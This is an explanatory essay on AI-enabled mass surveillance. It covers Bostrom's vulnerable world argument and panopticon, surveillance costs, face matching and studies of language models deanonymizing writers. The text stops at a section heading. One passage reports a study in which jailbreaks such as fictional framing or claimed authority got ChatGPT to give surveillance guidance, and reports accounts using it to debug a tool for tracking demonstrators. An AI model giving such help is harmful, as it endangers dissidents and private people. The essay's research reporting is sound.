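# AI-enabled surveillance and the balance of power between individuals and states

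## The case for watching everyone to stop a few

Surveillance is the systematic gathering of information about people in order to protect, influence or control them. States have practised it for as long as they have kept records, but they used to be able to watch only a small part of their population closely, because somebody had to follow the suspect, open the letters or listen to the tapes. Artificial intelligence (AI) software that recognises faces, transcribes speech and summarises text now does much of that work cheaply. This makes it more important to ask whether, in practice, a state can find a few dangerous people without burdening everyone else.

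Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing data on a whole population without prior suspicion of anyone in it, as when a camera network records every passer-by. Targeted surveillance means watching a named person or place because of a specific suspicion, as when detectives get a warrant to tap one phone. The malicious minority, whom the state hopes to find, is the small share of people who would do serious harm to others if they could. Preventive policing means detecting and stopping a crime before it happens, whereas courts and detectives mostly deal with crimes already committed.

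A monitoring system cannot read intentions directly, so it flags people or messages for closer attention. It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on someone the system is not meant to find, such as a chemistry teacher whose purchases resemble a bomb-maker's. A false negative is a failure to flag someone it is meant to find, such as a bomb-maker who avoids suspicious purchases. Looser criteria catch more bomb-makers but also flag more innocent people. Where to set the criteria depends on how bad each error would be, and the best-known argument for mass surveillance starts from a case in which one false negative could lead to millions of deaths.

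### A world where anyone could destroy a city

The argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

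Bostrom's main example is an altered history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom thinks civilisation was lucky that a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, any inventive science student could soon have destroyed a city. He thinks some people would have done it, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen, and that governments would have ended up confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and paying informants.

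He generalises from the example, claiming that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

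Nick Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. First, states cannot police preventively well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do what more than 99 per cent of people strongly reject. Second, states have no reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems between them. Third, human motives vary so widely that a few actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

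A line of probability shows why so small a fraction matters. Suppose that each person who has the means of mass destruction would use them with some small probability p, independently of everyone else. Among N such people the expected number of attackers is p × N, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. Take exactly one in a million. If ten thousand specialists have the means, the chance that at least one would use them is about 1 per cent. If a million people have them, it is about 63 per cent. If everybody does, an attack is a practical certainty and the expected number of attackers is about 8,300, since Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), using United Nations projections, puts the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026. (That counts infants, so a realistic figure would be somewhat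 lower.)

The more damage a technology can do, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If such a team could instead make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to end within a few years, because only one team anywhere has to succeed.

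Bostrom also describes technological threats to civilisation that watching individuals would do much less to prevent. If a new weapon rewards whichever state strikes first, the danger comes from governments, and stronger domestic control might even make conflict between them worse. If the danger is pollution by billions of people, regulators can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few cheats. The case for watching everyone rests on technologies like "easy nukes", which would put mass destruction within reach of almost anyone.

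### Why deterrence, secrecy and control of materials fall short

The usual way to prevent crime is to threaten punishment, and experiments can test whether surveillance makes that threat work better on ordinary offenders. Bostrom's argument does not depend on the result, because the residual consists of people who will act even if doing so harms them greatly. Some of them would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

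In the altered history, keeping the discovery secret requires Szilard to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the idea. Other laboratories will eventually make the same discovery anyway. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best.

Controls on materials work when the dangerous ingredient is scarce. Treaties and export controls are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. No government could restrict glass, metal and batteries in the same way.

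Bostrom also has little hope of halting research or improving human character. Stopping invention everywhere would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours delaying especially dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones. He suggests that halving the residual through better character would cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would need one willing attacker to ruin civilisation, or a hundred, or ten thousand, and Bostrom treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. On a logarithmic scale, halving the residual lowers it by only 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is a tenth of the range if the possibilities span three factors of ten and a twentieth if they span six.

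The remaining option is for states to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to do this. In Bostrom's view, a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would resemble a failed state that gives terrorists a safe haven. His argument for surveillance is therefore also an argument for global governance strong enough to impose it on unwilling states.

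### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive monitoring might look like. The name recalls the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century so that one unseen guard could observe any inmate. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with microphones and multidirectional cameras. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of how a government could apply such a system. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which software interprets in real time, classifying the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

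When the software flags something suspicious, the feed goes to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast offices staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" watches the video, listens to the audio and chooses a response. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view. If that does not settle the matter, the officer can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Wearers are arrested only if they ignore repeated warnings, which happens in a small fraction of cases.

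People may take the tag off only where other sensors do the same job, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Encrypting messages doesn't hide them from the system, because the cameras see what people type and what appears on their screens. To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom adds a variant in which an anonymised clip goes to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

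Software monitors everyone all the time, and a human looks only after it flags someone. Most people therefore receive little human attention, as long as the software rarely flags the innocent. Human review also limits the harm from many false positives. The chemistry teacher, for example, has an awkward conversation through a necklace and goes back to work. But the design still burdens people who are never flagged, because they have to wear the device and know that it is listening.

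Bostrom also considers cruder measures for a government that lacks such a system. It might jail anyone who, judging by unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. In "easy nukes", he expects that after a few great cities were ruined, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He cites no survey for this forecast. If each prisoner has a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, 99 in every hundred are innocent, which is almost the same ratio. In both cases precision, the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged, is about 1 per cent. At that precision, governments would have to jail about 830,000 innocent people to catch all 8,300 attackers in the one-in-a-million illustration. When offenders are that rare, even 1 per cent precision requires very good indicators.

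In milder versions, a state could bar people it only weakly suspects from the equipment they would need, or tag only those on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". The second option is close to targeted surveillance, but with a lower threshold of suspicion than most courts now accept. It also fails against anyone who gives no sign beforehand.

### The price of 140 dollars a head

Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person cost about US$140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8.30 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year, or 0.92 per cent of the $126.3 trillion that the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects for world output in 2026 at market exchange rates. Using the slightly smaller population of 8.2 billion given in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) barely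 changes the share. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world output is $222.8 trillion and the share is about 0.5 per cent.

The claim is better supported now than when he published it. In 2019, the same $140 for each of roughly 7.7 billion people came to about 1.2 per cent of world output at market rates and just under 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity. Inflation explains part of the improvement, since it raises world output in current dollars while the $140 stays fixed.

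Bostrom's $140 a person per year is the price at which the system would become affordable. He does not build it up from the cost of the parts, so it does not show that the system could be run for that amount. It comes to 38 cents a day, which would have to cover the device, the data connection, storage, machine interpretation, human review and the police who respond. If the system employed one reviewer for every thousand people, and each cost as much as average world output per person (about $15,200), the 8.3 million reviewers would take $15 of the $140. In the poorest countries, where output per person is a few hundred dollars a year, $140 a person would be a large part of national income, and somebody else would have to pay.

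Bostrom thinks the system, at $140, would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and shrink the budgets of police, courts and prisons. It would save this money only if governments used the tags against theft and assault as well as mass murder. The financial argument for the panopticon therefore depends on using it far more broadly than preventing catastrophes requires, and gives finance ministries a lasting reason to expand its use.

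### An open hypothesis, and a problem of timing

Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against the panopticon, though readers have often taken it for a recommendation. He says the case for surveillance is only as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also lists dangers. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion. A majority could impose its views on every part of life, leaving people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives nowhere to hide. People who assume that everything is on the record might become guarded and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

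In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković criticises the focus on policing but argues in Bostrom's defence that the measures Bostrom describes grow harsher only in proportion to the threat. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), sees the panopticon as an extreme solution, best considered if the hypothesis is highly likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent.

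Bostrom has an argument against waiting for that condition to be met, even though it sounds prudent. A reliable system would take many years to build, and the warning might be very short. A laboratory might publish a result, a blogger might work out how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale, and the authorities would have only days or hours to act. States would therefore need to have the system in place beforehand, perhaps unused. Bostrom accepts that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and that building it is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that if cameras were installed in every home and activated only by warrant, officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when worse people took over. Bostrom reaches no verdict, but his reasoning about timing favours building early, when the evidence for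 the threat is weakest.

### How many people want a catastrophe

Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, which he calls plausible but does not derive from data. His examples are two organisations that sought nuclear and biological weapons, Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. These examples show that some people want such weapons, but they are little help in estimating how many lone individuals do.

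Sceptics can also argue that most political violence is a means to something else, such as territory, money or the release of prisoners, and that a government can sometimes bargain with the people behind it. People who want destruction for its own sake are far fewer and probably less competent. Methods of killing large numbers of people have existed for decades, yet no small group has caused devastation near Bostrom's threshold.

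The best reply is that the argument holds even if such people are much rarer. At one in a hundred million, there would still be about 83 of them alive, and one is enough if a pathogen needs to be released only once. The lack of such attacks so far is also weak reassurance, because the means have been hard to obtain and the hypothesis concerns a future in which they are easy to obtain. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, a wartime American military chief with a background in physics and chemistry, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off. It is hard to believe that two small lumps of metal could destroy a city until one knows the relevant science, which makes the bomb an engineering problem.

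The disagreement is therefore mostly about technology. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make its own end almost inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are. He observes that many technology enthusiasts take the friendly version for granted, and that people's intuitions tend to follow their training, so an economist and a security expert have different ones. No ordinary test can decide between the hypotheses, because both concern every technology that people might ever invent. People can only judge how plausible each one is, which is weak grounds either for putting a camera on every person or for ruling out the danger.

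### Whether narrower controls would do

Ćirković objects to the urn analogy. He argues that drawing balls blindly works as a thought experiment but is a poor model of engineering, where each step builds on others and somebody can explain it. A breakdown baffles a driver who knows nothing about cars, but a mechanic has a rough mental map of what each part does and which parts tend to fail. Ćirković proposes a similar map of technology, a "tech tree" that would show in advance which branches are dangerous, so that governments could steer research away from them.

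Bostrom partly agrees. He allows that there may be early signs that a technology is dangerous, and advises against work on laser methods of enriching uranium, for example. But identifying dangerous technologies helps only if the people who identify them can keep others from pursuing them indefinitely. A detailed guide to the cheapest routes to mass destruction would also be useful to the people it was meant to stop, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can raise risk in this way.

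A more familiar alternative is to watch the dangerous activity and leave the population alone. In biology, Bostrom suggests that authorities could track key materials and equipment, monitor scientists inside certain laboratories, run background checks on staff, and require suppliers to know their customers. A few closely watched firms could also make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. The probability formula shows why such measures could accomplish a great deal early on. When only ten thousand people have the means, screening them covers the whole risk. Some of this already exists. The United States tightened its vetting of people with access to dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001. Bostrom notes that existing efforts lack global coordination and emphasize physical samples, while information is becoming the greater concern.

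He replies that the narrow approach protects only against special cases, and perhaps only for a time. Once a technique becomes easy and its ingredients common, the ten thousand become millions. Better defences, such as vaccines, air filtration or stronger buildings, face a similar objection. They might blunt a particular weapon, but the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on them alone, since they would have to work in every domain where a weapon of mass destruction is possible. The agenda also lists as open questions when surveillance could prevent such harm and how to design it with little risk of abuse.

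Bostrom says that the chance of intercepting an attack depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. In "easy nukes", someone handling a battery and a pane of glass could appear to be doing a household repair, and the whole job might take minutes, which leaves almost no time to intervene. Universal surveillance has its best chance when preparation takes weeks and involves unusual steps, but controls on equipment, suppliers and laboratories also have a good chance in those cases. The argument for watching everyone therefore depends on there being many technologies that are too common for such controls but still slow enough to interrupt. Bostrom thinks that a state making full use of existing technology could already cover "a considerable chunk" of the range of scenarios, but he does not show how much of that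 chunk narrower controls would miss.

### The watcher as the greater danger

Governments have killed far more people than lone attackers have, and many of the worst cases took place inside a state's own borders. A system that lets officials see everything would remove some of the checks that dissidents, journalists and rival politicians now place on rulers, and AI could let an autocrat do without loyal human informers. People who want to do harm on a large scale, and can no longer do it on their own because of the surveillance, would also have a strong reason to seek jobs running the system.

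Bostrom responds that designers could split control, so that the system runs only when several independent bodies consent, and could give each official only the information that a legitimate task requires. He calls this structured transparency and sees no fundamental barrier to it, though he leaves open how likely it is in practice. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a crude one begun in panic after an attack, which would lower the overall risk of tyranny. Even if the risk rose, he thinks it might be worth accepting. Nielsen is more reluctant, but he too wants people to think about the design problem before dismissing it. He remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen, and he finds it curious how little harm has followed.

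A rough inequality clarifies the disagreement. Let p be the chance that an easy technology of mass destruction appears, e the share of the resulting catastrophes that surveillance would prevent, and q the extra chance of lasting tyranny that surveillance brings. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and we ignore the everyday harms of being watched, building the system makes sense only when p × e is greater than q. With p at 10 per cent and e at one half, a system that adds more than five percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny does more harm than good. Bostrom gives no values for p, e or q. His claim that there is some reason to increase surveillance capacity requires only that p and e be above zero, but deciding whether to build the system requires estimates of all three.

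Ćirković adds that the quantities may depend on each other, because he suspects that oppression enlarges the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites an alien civilisation to invade. On this view, totalitarianism has radicalised a significant part of the residual. If surveillance creeps towards totalitarianism, it produces more such people, who then seem to justify more surveillance. He recommends working to limit totalitarian movements and to deradicalise potential attackers, which he thinks would gain time even if it never reduced their number to zero.

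His main illustration is fictional, and although he cites a long scholarly literature on totalitarian ideology, he doesn't estimate how many people surveillance turns towards mass violence. Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning also limits the effect in both directions. If halving the number of would-be attackers lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it raises the risk by about as much, and a radicalising system would have to multiply their number many times over to raise the risk substantially. The net effect then depends on how reliably the system intercepts them. If surveillance doubles the number of people who try, a system that stops nine attempts in ten still leaves fewer successful attacks than before, while one that stops four in ten leaves more.

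## How AI turns scattered records into a watch on each person

### When watching took people

Close surveillance used to need an enormous staff. By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. East Germany had 16 million people (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), so there was one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants, and one employee or collaborator for every 57. At one for every 57, watching the whole world today would take about 145 million people.

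The Stasi also had trouble using what it collected. It left 111 kilometres of records, including 12 kilometres of file cards that the Stasi Records Archive says came from about 5,700 separate indexes. An officer checking whether a man in an intercepted letter also appeared in an informer's report might have had to search several indexes by hand.

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what it cost American federal agents to track one suspect secretly and continuously. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. A covert tail takes five cars, so that one is in place to follow whichever way the suspect turns. Their estimates for 28 days of tracking include wages, fuel and service fees, but leave out equipment and the time spent reviewing the results.

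| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars in covert pursuit | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| Phone location from the dearest carrier | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| GPS device attached to the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper cost only about 60 per cent less than the five cars, because two agents still had to follow the signal by car day and night. With the GPS device, agents only had to fit and remove it, and it cost about one 770th as much as the five cars. Bankston and Soltani add that when police track many people at once, the cost per person approaches zero.

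Once data became cheap to collect, there were too few people to examine it. James Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, gathered far more than it could analyse in real time, and that nobody watches what London's cameras record. Banks send the US Treasury's financial crime office about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year, and the office reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read such archives continuously, and their providers charge by the word.

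### From raw records to a flag

The process begins with collecting records. Cameras film the street, and number-plate readers log each passing plate with the time and place. Phones report their position to the network several times a minute. People post their opinions online, and companies sell records of movements and web browsing, which American agencies can buy without a warrant. Private parties gather much of this for their own reasons. The essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives the example of shopkeepers who film the pavement outside their shops. Police could never afford a stakeout on every corner, but a network of such cameras could put a city under nearly complete surveillance.

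Linking then joins the records that belong to one person, which is easy when two records share a phone number or an email address. Ball describes how a person ties an anonymous account to a real name and perhaps a home address by connecting a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or by using X once to log in to a delivery service. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that powerful AI can assemble such scattered, individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

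Where records share no identifier, software has to judge resemblance. In face recognition, a neural network (a program that learns from examples) converts each photograph into a vector, which is a list of perhaps 128 or 512 numbers. Training adjusts the network until two photographs of the same person give vectors that lie close together and photographs of different people give vectors that lie far apart. To compare a passer-by's vector a with a stored vector b, the software calculates the distance between them:

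d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

It reports a match if d is below a threshold the operator chooses. A program that ChatGPT wrote for Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, used 0.6. Lowering the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. False positives also become more likely as the database grows. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, while searching for a stranger among a million stored faces takes a million, each with another chance of a false match. A threshold that is safe for unlocking a phone can therefore produce a long list of wrong names in a search, which is one reason police use of the technology is contentious.

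Once records are joined, AI can interpret them to draw conclusions about the person. A language model can summarise a year of posts in a paragraph and infer things the writer never stated. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) cites AutoProfiler, a set of four cooperating models that extracts personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with a reported accuracy of 85 to 92 per cent. Images also reveal traits. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* recounts a 2018 experiment in which a neural network guessed sexual orientation from dating photographs with about 80 per cent success, compared with about 60 per cent for human judges. Half the faces belonged to gay people, which made the task much easier than it would be among the general population. Critics also argued that the network had mostly picked up hairstyles and other choices of presentation. If they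 are right, people can still hide the trait by changing how they present themselves.

Software can also map who knows whom. It treats each person as a point and each exchange of messages as a line between two points, then identifies the people most central to the network. One common measure, eigenvector centrality, gives each person a score proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores. Somebody who talks to three well-connected organisers can therefore rank above somebody with thirty friends who have few other contacts. The calculation needs only records of who contacted whom, not the content of their messages.

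The last step is action, usually an alert, a score or a list. In one design that ChatGPT produced for Hussain, weak face matches went to a regional dashboard, stronger ones triggered an automatic notification, and the strongest went straight to officers' mobile devices. Such systems compare faces with a watchlist, a list of known people to look for. An alert can also trigger a penalty, such as a travel ban or a frozen bank account, with no officer involved. Hussain cites reports on China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links identity cards to physical characteristics and checks continuously for behaviour that the authorities associate with unrest. Officials have sometimes intervened based on its probabilistic results.

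### Naming anonymous writers

Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify a person. Lermen and colleagues note that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans, and that four points in place and time single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. In 2008 two computer scientists matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on another site. But such attacks needed structured data or a skilled investigator with time to spare. Most people who posted under a pseudonym were safe because nobody would make the effort to identify them.

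Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove that protection. They took the accounts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names and other direct identifiers. They gave what remained to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and carry out several steps by itself. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67 per cent. It named 25 wrongly and nearly always declined to guess about the rest, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. A human investigator might need hours for the same work, and Bankston and Soltani put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour.

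To see how much each step contributed, the team built a second attack with separate stages. A model first extracted identifying details from each user's posts. Software then converted these details into vectors, much as it does with faces, and picked the 100 nearest candidates from a pool of about 89,000. A stronger model chose among them and gave a confidence score, and the attackers kept only answers above a threshold. With the threshold set for 99 per cent precision, the full method found 45.1 per cent of the 987 people sought. Vector search alone found 4.4 per cent, and an adaptation of the Netflix technique found 0.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from a model reading the shortlist and reasoning about it.

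These users had published the link to their real names, so they were probably less careful than people who want to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also ran a harder test. They split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, leaving a gap of a year between the halves, and the models matched the halves for about a third of the users at 99 per cent precision. People who had written more were much easier to match. In a separate test on film discussions, at 90 per cent precision, the method identified 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their data and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

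In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix data. They gave AI agents two of a person's film ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records the ratings came from. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 79.2 per cent right and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 got 53.3 per cent, against 56.0 per cent for the purpose-built method of 2008 (60.2 per cent with a looser setting). With four ratings, Claude got 97.3 per cent and GPT-5 94.8, both better than the older method's best result of 91.8. With eight, every method got at least 97 per cent. The agents' advantage was therefore largely limited to cases with few ratings, and with only two, GPT-5 alone had it. More significantly, the agents needed only instructions in plain English.

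The same team gave an agent 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, excluding any in which users had searched for their own names. The agent found 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm. The researchers had chosen histories rich in local detail, so the one-in-four rate can't be generalized to all search users. But each success attached a name to a list of anonymous queries about illness, debt or divorce. Claude 4.5 also identified the right person in 16 of 20 constructed cases, even though it had been asked only for ordinary analysis. When instructed to protect privacy, the models identified people less often but also did somewhat worse on the task.

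Conversations with chatbots are shorter and harder to attribute. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI company that holds its registered users' old conversations and tries to recognise the same people when they return through an anonymising service. The company could correctly attribute at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of some 30 programmers, but for no more than about 10 per cent of several hundred general users. At the matching threshold that gave these results, it also mistook one in ten people who had never registered for registered users. Among general users, if strangers were as numerous as registered users, the company would wrongly identify at least as many people as it correctly identified. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference.

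A short passage can be enough for AI to identify someone who publishes a great deal. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It also named her from a school progress report and a 15-year-old college application essay. Stevens, a much more obscure writer, repeated the test with the same result in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). These trials were informal, and Claude could not identify the writers when Piper tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names. For one friend, though, it guessed two of her close friends, apparently because people who talk to each other pick up the same habits of style.

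### ChatGPT as a surveillance adviser

A state without a large intelligence service might lack the expertise to put such a system together. Hussain and Nicholas Vincent examined how much of that expertise a free chatbot would provide. They wrote 110 requests in seven categories, based on earlier research into misuse and on reports of real surveillance systems. Between March and May 2026, they typed each request into the public ChatGPT website without logging in. They counted a request as answered if the reply contained substantive guidance.

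| Category | Requests | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cameras, sensors and checkpoints | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 71% |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 65% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |
| Inferring private traits | 16 | 69% |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 53% |
| Systems that combine several of these | 12 | 92% |

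ChatGPT answered 73 of the 110 requests. Half were plain instructions, and it answered 33 of those 55. The other half used jailbreaks, which are tricks such as a fictional setting or a claim of official authority, and it answered 40 of those. Jailbreaks therefore helped somewhat, but ChatGPT answered most of the plain requests too. It treated a request for simultaneous face recognition on 500 cameras as an ordinary engineering problem, which it might be for another user, since the same design could serve an airport. When asked about an AI tool for suppressing protest, it declined to help identify dissidents but then described how a government would combine cameras, phone records and social media to find the organisers.

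The percentages apply only to this set of requests, because the researchers developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT. One person judged the replies, although two AI models used as checks agreed with her between 84.5 and 95.5 per cent of the time. Nobody built the systems to see whether they worked, and nobody measured how much an ordinary web search would have provided. Hussain accepts that much of the material already exists in manuals and forums and that a skilled surveillance engineer would barely be slowed without the chatbot. Less capable users benefit because they get the material in one place and can ask follow-up questions. Some people already use chatbots this way. In February 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned accounts that had used it to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities.

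### What it costs to read everyone's messages

A rough calculation shows how far the cost of monitoring a person has fallen. Suppose someone sends and receives a total of 200 messages a day, of 15 words each. Those 3,000 words come to about 4,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. The model's instructions and a running profile of the person would together add 2,000 tokens, and the note the model writes at the end of the day would add 400.

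AnotherWrapper's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite Pricing* (2026) lists one of Google's cheap models at $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. At those prices, reading a day's messages costs 0.18 cents and writing a note on them costs 0.10 cents, or about a dollar a year in total. Google Cloud's price list puts the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon at $4 and $20 per million from December 2026, which raises the total to about $12 a year. A human analyst who reads 250 words a minute would need 12 minutes to read the messages and perhaps three more to write the note. The last column of the table applies each rate to a country with East Germany's 16 million people.

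| Reader | One person for a year | 16 million people for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $1.02 | $16 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $11.70 | $187 million |
| Human analysts at $50 an hour | $4,560 | $73 billion |

Using people would take about 560,000 full-time analysts, six times the Stasi's entire salaried staff. The cheap model would cost about 1/4,500 as much, and the strong one about 1/390. The estimate could be several times too high or too low. Google charges for a model's reasoning as output, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning per person each day would raise the strong model's price to about $26 a year. But most messages have both a sender and a receiver inside the country, so the state could lower the cost by reading each one only once. The comparison also ignores quality. A cheap model may miss a joke or a code word that a good analyst would catch.

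Once a machine reads the records, human labor becomes the main expense again. If the system flags one person in a thousand each day and an analyst spends 15 minutes on each flag, checking the 16,000 daily flags would take about 560 analysts and cost $73 million a year, more than four times the total cost of the cheap model. A government that wants to save money therefore has a reason either to flag fewer people or to act on flags that nobody has checked.

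Video costs much more to process than text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, from March 2026, estimates that processing footage from all of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. The estimate assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. It also assumes the government can get images from every camera, and it leaves out the cost of transmitting them.

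On the same assumptions, one camera costs about $315 a year, or $950 at Flash-Lite's price. Bostrom's "freedom tag", which would film everything its wearer does, could not run on a general-purpose model for $140 a person, even if the model processed only one image every ten seconds. A simpler program could screen the footage first and pass on only the unusual moments, and the podcast's forecast is that prices will fall tenfold each year. A single tenfold fall would cut the cost per tag to between $32 and $95. Reading everybody's messages is already within the budget of almost any state that can get hold of them.

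### Missing records, locked messages and wrong names

Getting hold of the records is often the hard part. A model can interpret only what somebody has recorded, and people with the thinnest records are the hardest to find, as were Piper's friends and the Reddit users with only one film in common. A careful plotter can pay cash, leave the phone at home and write nothing down. Existing records are spread across many companies and agencies, in different formats and under different rules, and combining them can still be slow. AI therefore gives a state its fullest view of people who live openly online, whether or not they are the people it is looking for.

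End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and receiver's devices can read it. The company that carries the message cannot hand over the text for a model to read, but it may still know who wrote to whom and when, which is enough to map their contacts. A state can also get around the encryption by seizing a phone or joining the conversation. Ball describes a hypothetical in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that build up posting histories over months and then gain entry to protesters' encrypted groups. He argues that the technology for this already exists.

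Errors in linking are harder to notice than gaps in the data. At 90 per cent precision, one name in ten belongs to the wrong person, and a file usually depends on several links. If a system links a face to a name, the name to a phone and the phone to an online account, and each link is independently 95 per cent reliable, the whole chain is right only about 86 per cent of the time. Links can be wrong because family members share phones and computers, or because strangers have the same name. After a wrong link, the model adds everything it infers from one person's records to another person's file, where it looks like additional evidence.

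Models also give made-up reasons for their answers. Piper noticed that when Claude and ChatGPT named her correctly, their explanations were often nonsense. Claude wrote that effective altruists, members of a charity movement, are known to love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. She thinks the models detect tiny habits of style and make up a chain of deductions afterwards. They can do the same when they are wrong, as when Claude mistook one of her friends for another. An officer who receives a flag with a fluent explanation cannot tell from the explanation whether the flag is sound. Checking it means going back to the original records, which takes the staff time the system was supposed to save.

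## Why rare offenders are hard to pick out without flagging the innocent

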